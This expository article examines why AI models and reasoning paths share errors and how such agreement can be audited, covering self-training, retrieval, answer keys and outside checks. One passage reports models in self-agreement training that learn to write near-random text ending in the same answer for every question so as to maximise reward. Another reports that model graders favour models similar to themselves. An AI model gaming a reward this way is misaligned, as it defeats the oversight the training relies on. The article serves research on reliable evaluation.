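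Agreement between models can be informative even when voting is less accurate than the best single model. Liu had four models write programs for 164 short tasks and counted programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. The program chosen by vote passed the final tests on 90.9% of tasks, compared with 93.3% for the best model. But when all four programs agreed, as they did on 147 tasks, the chosen program passed 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% on the other 17.

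## Why do different paths share errors?

Paths can share errors because their models learned from the same text, one model learned from another's answers, later training concentrated each model on fewer answers, or the paths read the same material before answering. Experiments have directly shown the effects of later training and shared reading. The evidence is weaker for learning from the same text or from another model's answers, since researchers outside a company can rarely see or change what its models learn from. Some apparent errors come from faults in the questions or the answer key.

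### The same training text

A language model learns to predict the text in its training data. Suppose people get some fact wrong in 70% of the sentences that mention it. A model that matches those frequencies exactly will give the wrong version a probability of 0.7, so a vote over many samples will nearly always return it. Another company's model trained on much the same web pages will learn the same preference. Real models also use context, such as whether a sentence comes from an encyclopaedia or a forum, so the most common version doesn't always win.

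If training text matters more than a model's internal design, models with different designs should still make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree beyond chance. Let c be the probability that the two choose the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Let c₀ be the same probability for two models that are equally accurate but otherwise unrelated, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Then

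similarity = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Across 130 open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. They also compared Falcon3 Mamba with models of about the same size that use the transformer, the design behind most language models. Falcon3 Mamba uses a different design but comes from the same developer as one of those models.

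| Pair of models | Similarity before instruction tuning | Similarity after it |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Before instruction tuning (further training on example requests and responses), the two Falcon models were the most alike, even though one is a transformer and the other is a Mamba model. This suggests that shared data matters more than design. After tuning, transformers from different companies were the most alike, so design may matter more than Goel and colleagues conclude. The comparison included only one Mamba model, which is too few to settle the question.

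Models also converge on requests that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to requests such as "Write a metaphor about time", and most of the metaphors compared time to a river. On a measure of similarity in meaning, responses from different models to the same request scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, while responses to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

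*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two responses to the same request will look alike because they share a subject. In its analysis, responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored about 0.7 for similarity. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. This fairer comparison still shows some convergence, but much less.

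Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human responses for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models have narrowed human habits or only copied them. Copying alone would produce shared errors wherever the human habit is a mistake. To test this directly, researchers could train several models on texts that differ only in how often they repeat a misconception. None of these studies did that, so shared training text remains a plausible but undemonstrated cause of shared errors.

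### Learning from another model's answers

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, so the other models' mistakes appear in the training data as correct answers. Jiang and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to advertise phone cases. They could not test this explanation because the companies don't publish their training data.

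One of Goel and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a test. They trained a small model (the teacher) on correct labels and had it label new questions. They then trained a larger model (the student) on the teacher's labels and, for comparison, another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Every question had two options, so whenever the teacher and student were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer.

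On new questions that the teacher got wrong and the comparison copy got right, the student gave the teacher's wrong answer 28% of the time, averaged over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On such questions from its own training, it did so 44% of the time. The student would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, because training on a different half of the correct labels also changed about 10% of answers. Answers to questions that the teacher gets wrong may also be easier to change than most. The experiment shows that a student can inherit its teacher's errors, though it avoids most of them on new questions. It does not show how much of the similarity between commercial models arises this way.

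Shared errors also make it less reliable to have one model grade another's answers, because the grader may accept mistakes it would make itself. Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues found that, across nine graders, models more similar to the grader received higher grades, even after adjusting for accuracy.

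### Training that concentrates probability

Training after the initial stage can raise agreement between models without changing which answer each model is most likely to give. Suppose two models are most likely to give the same answer to every four-option question, and that answer is right half the time. If each model gives that answer with probability 0.4 and each other option with probability 0.2, their sampled answers match 28% of the time, and the similarity score is only 0.04. If further training raises the probability of that answer from 0.4 to 1, their answers always match and the score is 1.

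The rise in similarity after instruction tuning may therefore come partly from sharper probabilities. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers' use of similar instruction data is another reason. A version of their score that ignores probabilities also rose with accuracy, so sharpening cannot fully explain that trend. Althoubi found that switching on reasoning in a model with fixed weights also concentrated errors, so training is not the only cause.

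Models still produce the less common answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable metaphors that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so the prompt mainly made the models more likely to use other ideas they already produced.

These comparisons involve finished models that differ in many ways. Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself give clearer evidence of causation, because the researchers choose the reward and can follow its effects.

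### When agreement becomes the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program takes the most common answer as the label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
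4. Training on 32 of the responses makes the rewarded ones more probable, and the next round starts from the updated model.

The method produced large gains in mathematics and smaller, less consistent ones on GPQA:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 26.9% → 46.7% |
| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 57.8% → 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
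| GPQA Diamond | 29.1% → 27.7% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the model did more than memorise the answers from that vote.

It is surprising that this works when many of the labels are wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were right only 37% of the time at the start, yet 92% of the individual rewards were what the answer key would have given. Suppose the label is wrong, a share m of the responses match it, and a share a are right. The rewards are wrong for those two groups and correct for everyone else:

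share of correct rewards = 1 − m − a

The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's responses, so most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label and correctly received no reward. On a true-or-false question, a wrong label makes every reward wrong, because each response either matches the label or is correct (m + a = 1). GPQA questions have only four options, which may be one reason the gains there were smaller.

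The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because most of the correct rewards are zeros. When a label is wrong, every positive reward goes to the same wrong answer, and the right answer gets zero, just like the other wrong answers.

Some of the gains may also have little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, a lower share than at any of the next three levels of difficulty. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens, so it had probably learned to finish its answers properly.

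### When training on agreement collapses

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used nearly the same method on a much larger set of 17,398 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when they trained with the correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while agreement jumped. The model had begun writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. Identical answers always match the majority, so this strategy earns the highest possible reward. The answers would also be perfectly stable under any rewording of the questions.

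A model's reasoning paths can increasingly agree on a wrong answer well before the model reaches this extreme. In the hypothetical example below, the leading answer is wrong, and each round of training doubles its odds.

| Rounds of training | Leading answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

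If the correct answer had started with 40% and the wrong one with 35%, the same training would have raised accuracy to 84%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence tend to strengthen its initial preferences in this way. In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such method. The timing of the fall depended on how well the model's initial confidence matched whether its answers were correct, not on technical choices in the training.

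Taking more samples reduces random variation in the vote, but not the model's tendency to favor a wrong answer. In one experiment in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using 64 responses per question instead of 16 made training steadier. In another, a small Qwen model was trained on AIME 2025, and its agreement rate approached 1 while its accuracy fell to zero.

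Average accuracy can hide declines on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai et al., 2026) tracked each problem during training. Across three models and two test sets, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, and the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they had failed before. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%, because Qwen3-4B already solved most of them reliably. The Llama model's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so many of its declines were probably small.

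Lin and colleagues also found an early warning of falling accuracy that needs no answer key. The *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, dropped before accuracy did. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after the drop. The flip rate also drops when a correct answer wins, so a drop shows that the vote has settled but not whether the winning answer is correct.

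Their remedy gives less weight to labels that keep changing and adds a small reward for minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also often skips problems where the vote was once contested but has since settled. With the Llama model, it cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided collapse in three ways. They stopped training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, or trained only on the one-third of problems with the highest initial agreement. They also tried taking all the labels from a fixed copy of the original model, which kept training stable because the model could no longer increase its reward by changing the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a stricter rule that rewards an answer only when the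 consensus is strong, and also marks some answers as probably wrong.

All of these methods except early stopping rely only on models' own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that gives more weight to votes that pass a check with an outside tool, which can overturn a wrong majority. Wrong majorities became much more common as problems got harder.

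A small training set also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, probably because the model could settle on a separate answer to each problem and then had nothing more to gain. Small sets also avoided collapse in work by He and colleagues. But the Qwen model's failure on AIME 2025 shows that training on a small set can still reinforce wrong majority answers.

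### Reading the same material

Many systems look up documents before answering. If every path relies on the same misleading document, they can all make the same mistake, however different their models are. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once after reading a report that an automated system had compiled from a radiology reference source. All the models received the same report.

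| | No report | Same report for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Median agreement rate | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Questions with a wrong majority | 16 | 20 |
| Questions with at least 80% agreement and under 40% of models right | 1 | 3 |

The report raised the models' average accuracy but didn't improve the majority vote. Weak models gained the most. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54% to 76%, while DeepSeek-R1's went from 88% to 84%, a change that could be due to chance. On many questions the report probably corrected models that the majority had already outvoted, which raises average accuracy and agreement but doesn't change the vote's result.

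The increases from 16 wrong majorities to 20 and from one coordinated failure to three could each be due to chance. But in the worst individual cases, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points, which means that about 27 of the 34 models switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

The questions and models were the same in both conditions, so the report very likely caused the overall rise in agreement. The experiment can't show whether sharing one report mattered, because no condition gave each model its own. Models that searched separately might have found different evidence, or all found the same misleading page.

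### Faults in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong and every model is right, a test will record a unanimous error. Suppose the key is wrong on a share w of the questions, each model's true error rate is e, and the models' true errors are independent. Ignore the chance that a model's own mistake happens to match the faulty key. The measured error rate is then q = e + w − ew, and

measured error correlation = w(1 − e) / q

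If an answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, two models with a true error rate of 5% appear to have an error correlation of 0.49, even though their errors are unrelated. If their true error rate is 30%, the apparent correlation is 0.10. Faulty keys therefore distort the measured correlation most on tests where models make few errors.

On inspection, such faults explained most of the "wrong" answers that nearly all of Bradley's models shared. In Liu's panel, accepting the three unanimous GPQA answers that differed from the key only in form or units would cut the error rate of unanimous answers from 23% to 12%. But Bradley and Liu examined only suspicious cases, so their counts don't give an error rate for a whole answer key.

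SycoBench-600, a set of 600 four-option questions, needed a larger correction. Its makers repaired 45 questions (7.5%) that had ambiguous or duplicate options. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) excluded those 45 from its analysis of answers that seven models had given before the repair. On the remaining 555 questions, the average error correlation was still 0.285, which made the seven models equivalent to 2.58 independent ones.

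Faulty keys can explain very little of that remaining correlation. A wrong key would usually make all seven models appear wrong, and that happened on only one question. Nee and colleagues don't report the correlation with the 45 questions included, so the effect of removing them is unknown. By the formula above, marking all seven models wrong on all 45 would by itself have produced a correlation of about 0.22 between models of the same average accuracy. The actual effect was probably smaller, because duplicate options can also split the models between two copies of the right answer, which hides agreement.

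Errors in the answer key distort the measured error rate of unanimous answers most when those answers are rarely wrong. If the key is wrong on 3% of them, a true error rate of 1% will appear as about 4%, and most of the apparent errors will be faults in the key. A true error rate of 30% will appear as about 32%, which hardly changes the conclusion. On MedXpertQA, 79% of unanimous answers were counted as wrong. For even half of all the unanimous answers to be right, the key would have to be wrong on more than a third of the questions where they were counted as wrong.

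## How can uninformative agreement be detected?

The surest way to detect uninformative agreement is to test the lines of reasoning on problems with known answers and count how often they all agree on a wrong one. Without known answers, a tester can still prove that two models share some errors by finding that both give the same contradictory answers, but agreement alone can't show that their other shared answers are correct. Finding the remaining errors requires a check that doesn't depend on what the lines of reasoning have in common.

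### Auditing the unanimous answers

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether agreement is informative. The table gives invented results for two systems, each tested on 200 labelled problems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 200 problems | 80% | 80% |
| Unanimous answers | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong among the unanimous answers | 6 (5%) | 24 (20%) |
| Wrong among the other 80 | 34 (42.5%) | 16 (20%) |

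Agreement is useful evidence in System A but not in System B, where unanimous answers are wrong exactly as often as the others. The count should include only wrong answers that match, whereas the co-failure rate also includes problems on which the paths give different wrong answers.

Six errors in 120 is a small sample, so the true error rate could be well above or below 5%. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range. Its upper end U is the error rate at which six or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time:

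sum over k = 0 to 6 of C(120, k) × U^k × (1 − U)^(120 − k) = 0.025

Here C(120, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems from 120. The lower end of the 95% interval is the error rate at which six or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from 1.9% to 10.6%, so System A's unanimous answers could be wrong anywhere from about one time in fifty to about one time in ten.

If an audit found no errors in 100 unanimous answers, the interval would run from 0 to 3.6%. A tester who needs only an upper limit can solve (1 − U)^100 = 0.05 instead and be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 unanimous answers without an error. Hard questions may produce few unanimous answers. The four models in Liu's panel agreed on 26 of 198 GPQA questions, and at that rate even 120 unanimous answers would take about 900 labelled questions. These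 calculations also assume that the problems are drawn independently from the kind the system will face. Ten variants of one problem provide much less information than ten different problems.

Trying several agreement thresholds and reporting the best one makes the result look better than it is. *Unanimously Wrong*, the study of medical questions, uses a test that corrects for this. Suppose a developer will accept an error rate of up to 10%. If the true rate were exactly 10%, six or fewer errors in 120 would occur 3.8% of the time, so System A passes a test at the 5% level. If the developer had tried four thresholds, each would have to pass at the 1.25% level, and System A would fail.

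Raising the agreement threshold may not remove shared errors. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and a Claude model had average agreement rates of about 0.85 and 0.78 when they gave the same wrong answer. Shuffling the answer options exposes a preference for one position, but Song and colleagues found that 17.8% to 21.5% of the language models' answers that stayed the same across eight orders were wrong.

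An audit should also record how the agreement arose. The system in *Unanimously Wrong* samples eight answers. If they differ, it looks up documents, shows the model its earlier answers and asks again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, one of the test sets, 13.4% of answers were wrong when all eight agreed at once, compared with 58.2% when the system took four rounds to reach a conclusion. A single error rate for early and late agreement would hide this difference. The prompt for later rounds told the model to converge, so late agreement was partly a result of that instruction.

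The answer key also needs to be checked. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models' answers to 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, all the usable answers agreed with each other but not with the key. The key may be wrong in many of these cases, but the models also shared real mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions.

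Someone therefore has to inspect each apparent error. If two of System A's six were faults in the key, the error rate would fall to 3.3%, with an interval from 0.9% to 8.3%. However, inspecting only the apparent errors biases the error rate downwards, because a faulty key can also match a wrong unanimous answer, so a random sample of the apparent successes needs inspecting too.

### Contradictions that two models share

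Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how much shared error a tester can prove without labels. They had pairs of models judge the same claims, and defined false agreement as both models accepting a false claim. Suppose that the two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The covariance of their errors is P(both accept) − p₁p₂, and it also equals the error correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. Hence

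false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept is 0.5% when their errors are independent and 2.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. This share can be at most 5%, which happens when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

All the quantities in this formula require labels. To avoid needing them, Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. One pair consisted of the claims that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. Each model judges the two claims separately.

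| True claim | False claim | What a tester without labels can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | The model has accepted a false claim |
| Rejects | Accepts | Nothing, because the verdicts are consistent |
| Accepts | Rejects | Nothing, because the verdicts are consistent |
| Rejects | Rejects | The model has rejected a true claim |

If both models accept both claims in a pair, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. A tester can count those six without knowing any arithmetic, so they know that false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the paper calls a flip.

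No analysis of the verdicts alone can reveal a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim in a pair and reject the true one. When both models accept the first claim and reject the second, they are both right if the first claim is true and both wrong if it is false, but their verdicts are the same either way. The only certain upper limit on false agreement is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, and this limit is usually far too high to be useful.

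In the egg problem, the two claims could be "30 of the eggs came in trays" and "The number of eggs that came in trays was not 30". Two models that count trays instead of eggs will both reject the first claim and accept the second. Their verdicts are consistent, so the check doesn't detect their shared mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues applied the check to 15 open models on four datasets. The models answered yes or no without reasoning first, and many tended to say yes to almost anything. Before any correction for this tendency, the check found 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset, because both models had accepted both claims. After the researchers adjusted the cut-off for a "yes" to remove the tendency, the check found 30% to 78%.

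On the three harder datasets, claims accepted by both models in a typical pair were false 8% to 37% of the time, but the check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. A result near zero doesn't show that errors are rare, because a model that has learned to avoid contradictions can score zero however many errors it makes. The guarantee also fails if two claims meant to contradict each other are badly written and both true, since accepting both is then correct.

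### Why a different model family changed so little

The same study compared pairs of models from one family with pairs from two, using probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) instead of the models' yes-or-no answers. With one kind of probe, using models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

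Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. The next table leaves them out and splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula.

| Probe and pair | Error correlation | Expected from error rates alone | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
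| First probe, same family | 0.36 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| First probe, different families | 0.30 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Second probe, same family | 0.42 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Second probe, different families | 0.38 | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so lowering it by a tenth or a fifth has little effect on the total. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is far more useful than checking who made the models.

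Gorbett and colleagues' result may not carry over to open questions. Each claim in their experiment had only two possible verdicts, so two wrong verdicts always matched. On a question with many possible answers, a model from another family could also help by making a different mistake, which their experiment could not show. Fact-checking, which usually has only a few possible verdicts, gave a similar result. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, one model audited verdicts that others had proposed. On claims that a single Qwen judge had got wrong, 24 of the 52 verdicts certified with a Qwen auditor were wrong, compared with 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor. This difference could be due to chance.

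Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted from most to least suspicious. When the detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, its AUROC (the chance of ranking a false agreement above a correct one) was 0.82 with the first kind of probe and 0.73 with the second. On datasets it was not trained on, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.66.

On a set of simple factual statements, reviewing the 10% of claims that the detector ranked most suspicious found 78% of the false agreements when it had trained on similar statements, but only 38% when it had trained on other datasets. In some cases, the detector trained on other datasets ranked claims worse than guessing, so a developer who didn't test it on new material could review the wrong claims.

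The detector did slightly better when it used only the better model's activations than when it used both models' activations, so its success did not come from comparing the models. Ordinary probes trained to tell true claims from false ones scored 0.90. Flagging claims that either probe had only narrowly accepted scored 0.77 with the second kind of probe and required no labels for shared errors.

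### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statisticians can estimate error rates from agreement when nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for patient records, in which several observers may record the same fact differently. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, then revises the guess by giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

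A simple case with three models, A, B and C, shows how this can work. Each question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and the models' errors are independent. If A and B have accuracies a and b, they match when both are right or both are wrong, so their matching rate is m = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This rearranges to 2m − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). The three pairs of models give three such equations, and solving them gives

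(2a − 1)² = (2m_AB − 1)(2m_AC − 1) / (2m_BC − 1)

If every pair matches on 68% of questions, the right-hand side is 0.36. Assuming the models are better than chance, each is 80% accurate.

Now suppose that all three models give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, and that each has an independent eight-in-nine chance of being right on the rest. Their accuracy is still 80%, but the shared errors raise each pair's agreement to 82%, so the formula overestimates their accuracy at 90%. That estimate implies that unanimous answers are right 99.9% of the time, but only 86% of them are.

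A tester cannot detect the mistake from the votes, because three independent models with the higher accuracy would produce exactly the same pattern of matches. With more models, a tester might notice more unanimous answers than independent models would produce. But easy questions that every model gets right would cause the same excess as misleading questions that every model gets wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues tried the method on their models. Two models can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone, so they used the lower of the two estimated error rates as a ceiling on false agreement. The measured rate of false agreement exceeded this estimated ceiling for 132 of 379 combinations of dataset and model pair, including 51 of 78 on film reviews. Kohli also used the method to combine the votes of nine models. The combined vote's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage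 points of a plain majority vote's on all four test sets, and higher on only one.

Knowing each model's error rates exactly doesn't solve the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which three judges vote 0, 1 and 1. Treating the judges as independent gives 97% confidence that the right label is 1, but the true probability is 4%. The second and third judges rarely both vote 1, and this combination of votes is 25 times as likely when the right label is 0. The example is contrived, and these votes would occur only about once in 400 cases.

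One approach is to estimate how the judges' votes depend on one another, which gave better results than older methods on three tasks with six models. *JABER* (2026) tracks two explanations of agreement, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments arrive. Both approaches must assume something about what a shared error looks like. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that without such an assumption, an error common to all the judges cannot be detected from their scores, because it shifts every score together and causes no disagreement.

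### Confronting an agreed answer with contrary evidence

New evidence might help where more votes can't. In *Unanimously Wrong*, the researchers took questions on which all eight samples agreed and had the model write search queries for evidence against its answer. They retrieved documents with those queries and asked the model to answer eight more times with the documents in view. They hoped that a model with real knowledge could explain why the evidence did not apply, while one with a misconception would change its answer.

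The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it had been right. The documents caused these changes, since telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the 746 unanimous answers on MedQA, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

Yet an answer that stays the same after the challenge is barely more reliable than before. With a neutral instruction, the documents changed 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Of the 746 unanimous answers, 100 were wrong, so about 12 wrong and 23 right answers changed. That leaves 88 wrong answers among the 711 that didn't change, an error rate of 12.4% instead of 13.4%.

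A finer score did better. It combined the share of the eight new answers that stayed the same with a measure of whether the eight original explanations supported one another. With a threshold set on labelled questions, it accepted 55% of the unanimous answers, of which 9.0% were wrong. The documents came from the system's usual medical library, so the check would probably miss a mistake that the library also contains.

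### Checks that do not rely on the paths' assumptions

An outside check is useful if wrong answers seldom pass it. Let e be the error rate of agreed answers, s the probability that a right answer passes, and f the probability that a wrong one does. Then

P(wrong, given that it passes) = ef / (ef + (1 − e)s)

If a check passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, it lowers System A's 5% error rate to 0.5% when f = 0.1 and leaves it at 5% when f = 1. f has to be estimated from wrong answers that the paths agreed on, because a check can catch most isolated mistakes and still miss every misreading the paths share. System A's audit contains only six such answers. If the check caught five of them, the exact confidence interval for the share it catches would run from 36% to 99.6%.

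| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Slips in arithmetic, and programs that crash | Whether the program computes what the question asks, and inputs nobody ran |
| Substituting the answer back | Values that break the conditions | Whether the conditions are right, and whether other solutions exist |
| Formal proof | Any step that does not follow | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
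| Values known by other means | Methods that compute the wrong quantity | Cases beyond the known values |

In the egg problem, substituting the mistaken answer of 3 back in as the number of trays reveals no error, because three trays and six boxes make nine containers and hold 66 eggs. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every logical step, would also accept a proof that t = 3 solves 6(9 − t) + 10t = 66, which is true even though the problem was to find 10t.

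A formal statement can also be wrong because it includes too many assumptions. If those assumptions are that there are nine containers, 66 eggs and no boxes, they contradict each other, and a checker will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. Someone still has to compare the statement with the question, although that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

### Five reductions and seven known values

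*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) describes two months of work by Padhi, a student-level mathematician, with Anthropic's model Claude. Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code, and Padhi chose the problems, ran the computations and insisted on checks. They solved five challenge problems and made partial progress on two others.

One of the unsolved problems is to count the ways to arrange the numbers from 1 to n so that no number is exactly 2 larger than the number two places before it. Claude had simplified the problem in five successive steps and checked each step against the previous one. A mistake in an early step could have passed all the later checks, just as thirty matching readings of one chain of reasoning can all repeat the same mistake.

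Padhi then ran a twenty-line script that compared the output of the whole chain with seven values obtained in other ways. Two of them had played no part in building the chain. For n = 8, a computer can list every arrangement and count 20,906 that qualify. The method writes this total as one part minus another. The first part is 18,806, so the second must be −2,100, which is what the chain gave. The chain also gave the correct value for n = 7, −301, and matched the other five values. If any of the reductions had contained an error, the chain would have been very unlikely to produce all seven numbers.

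The seven values supported the reductions but did not solve the problem, which is to prove a formula linking successive counts. A handful of values cannot establish a general rule either, as Padhi's work on Chomp shows. In this game, players take turns biting a chocolate bar, and whoever eats the poisoned corner loses. For bars with three full rows of width b and q further rows of one square each, Padhi looked for the value of q at which the player to move loses. It was 2b − 3 for every width from 2 to 6. At width 7 the formula gives 11, but the correct value is 12. A similar rule for four full rows also held five times and then failed.

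The five matches were weaker evidence than they seemed because the formula came from the same data. A straight line can pass through any two points, so only three of the five values tested the formula. By contrast, nothing in the chain of reductions could still be adjusted to fit the two new values.

Different checks caught different kinds of error. For another problem, a program computed a number with 8,367 digits by finding its remainders after division by many primes and combining them. Padhi compared the result with remainders for further primes, which tests whether the remainders were combined correctly. A program that computed the wrong quantity would still pass that test. To rule this out, Padhi also ran the program on small cases with published values and on an easier version of the problem that someone else had solved.

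Running code also produced some misleading results. One program gave correct values for small n but silently went wrong after about the 104th term. In another, rounding errors destroyed the data, and the output looked as it would if no solution existed. Padhi also describes a decomposition that was mathematically correct but useless for the problem, because the next step worked only on polynomials and the pieces were not polynomials. A proof checker could have approved the decomposition without revealing that it didn't apply.

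Padhi reports that comparison with an independently known quantity exposed every error on the project's list, and inspection exposed none. This is one person's account of one project, and the list would omit any errors that no known value could reveal.

A check also needs to be tested, because one that accepts everything gives the same result as a working check that finds no errors. When Padhi compared a formula with direct counts, the script also tested a version of the formula with one necessary part removed. That version disagreed with the counts in exactly the cases where the missing part mattered, so the full formula's match could not have been due to a comparison too weak to detect the difference.
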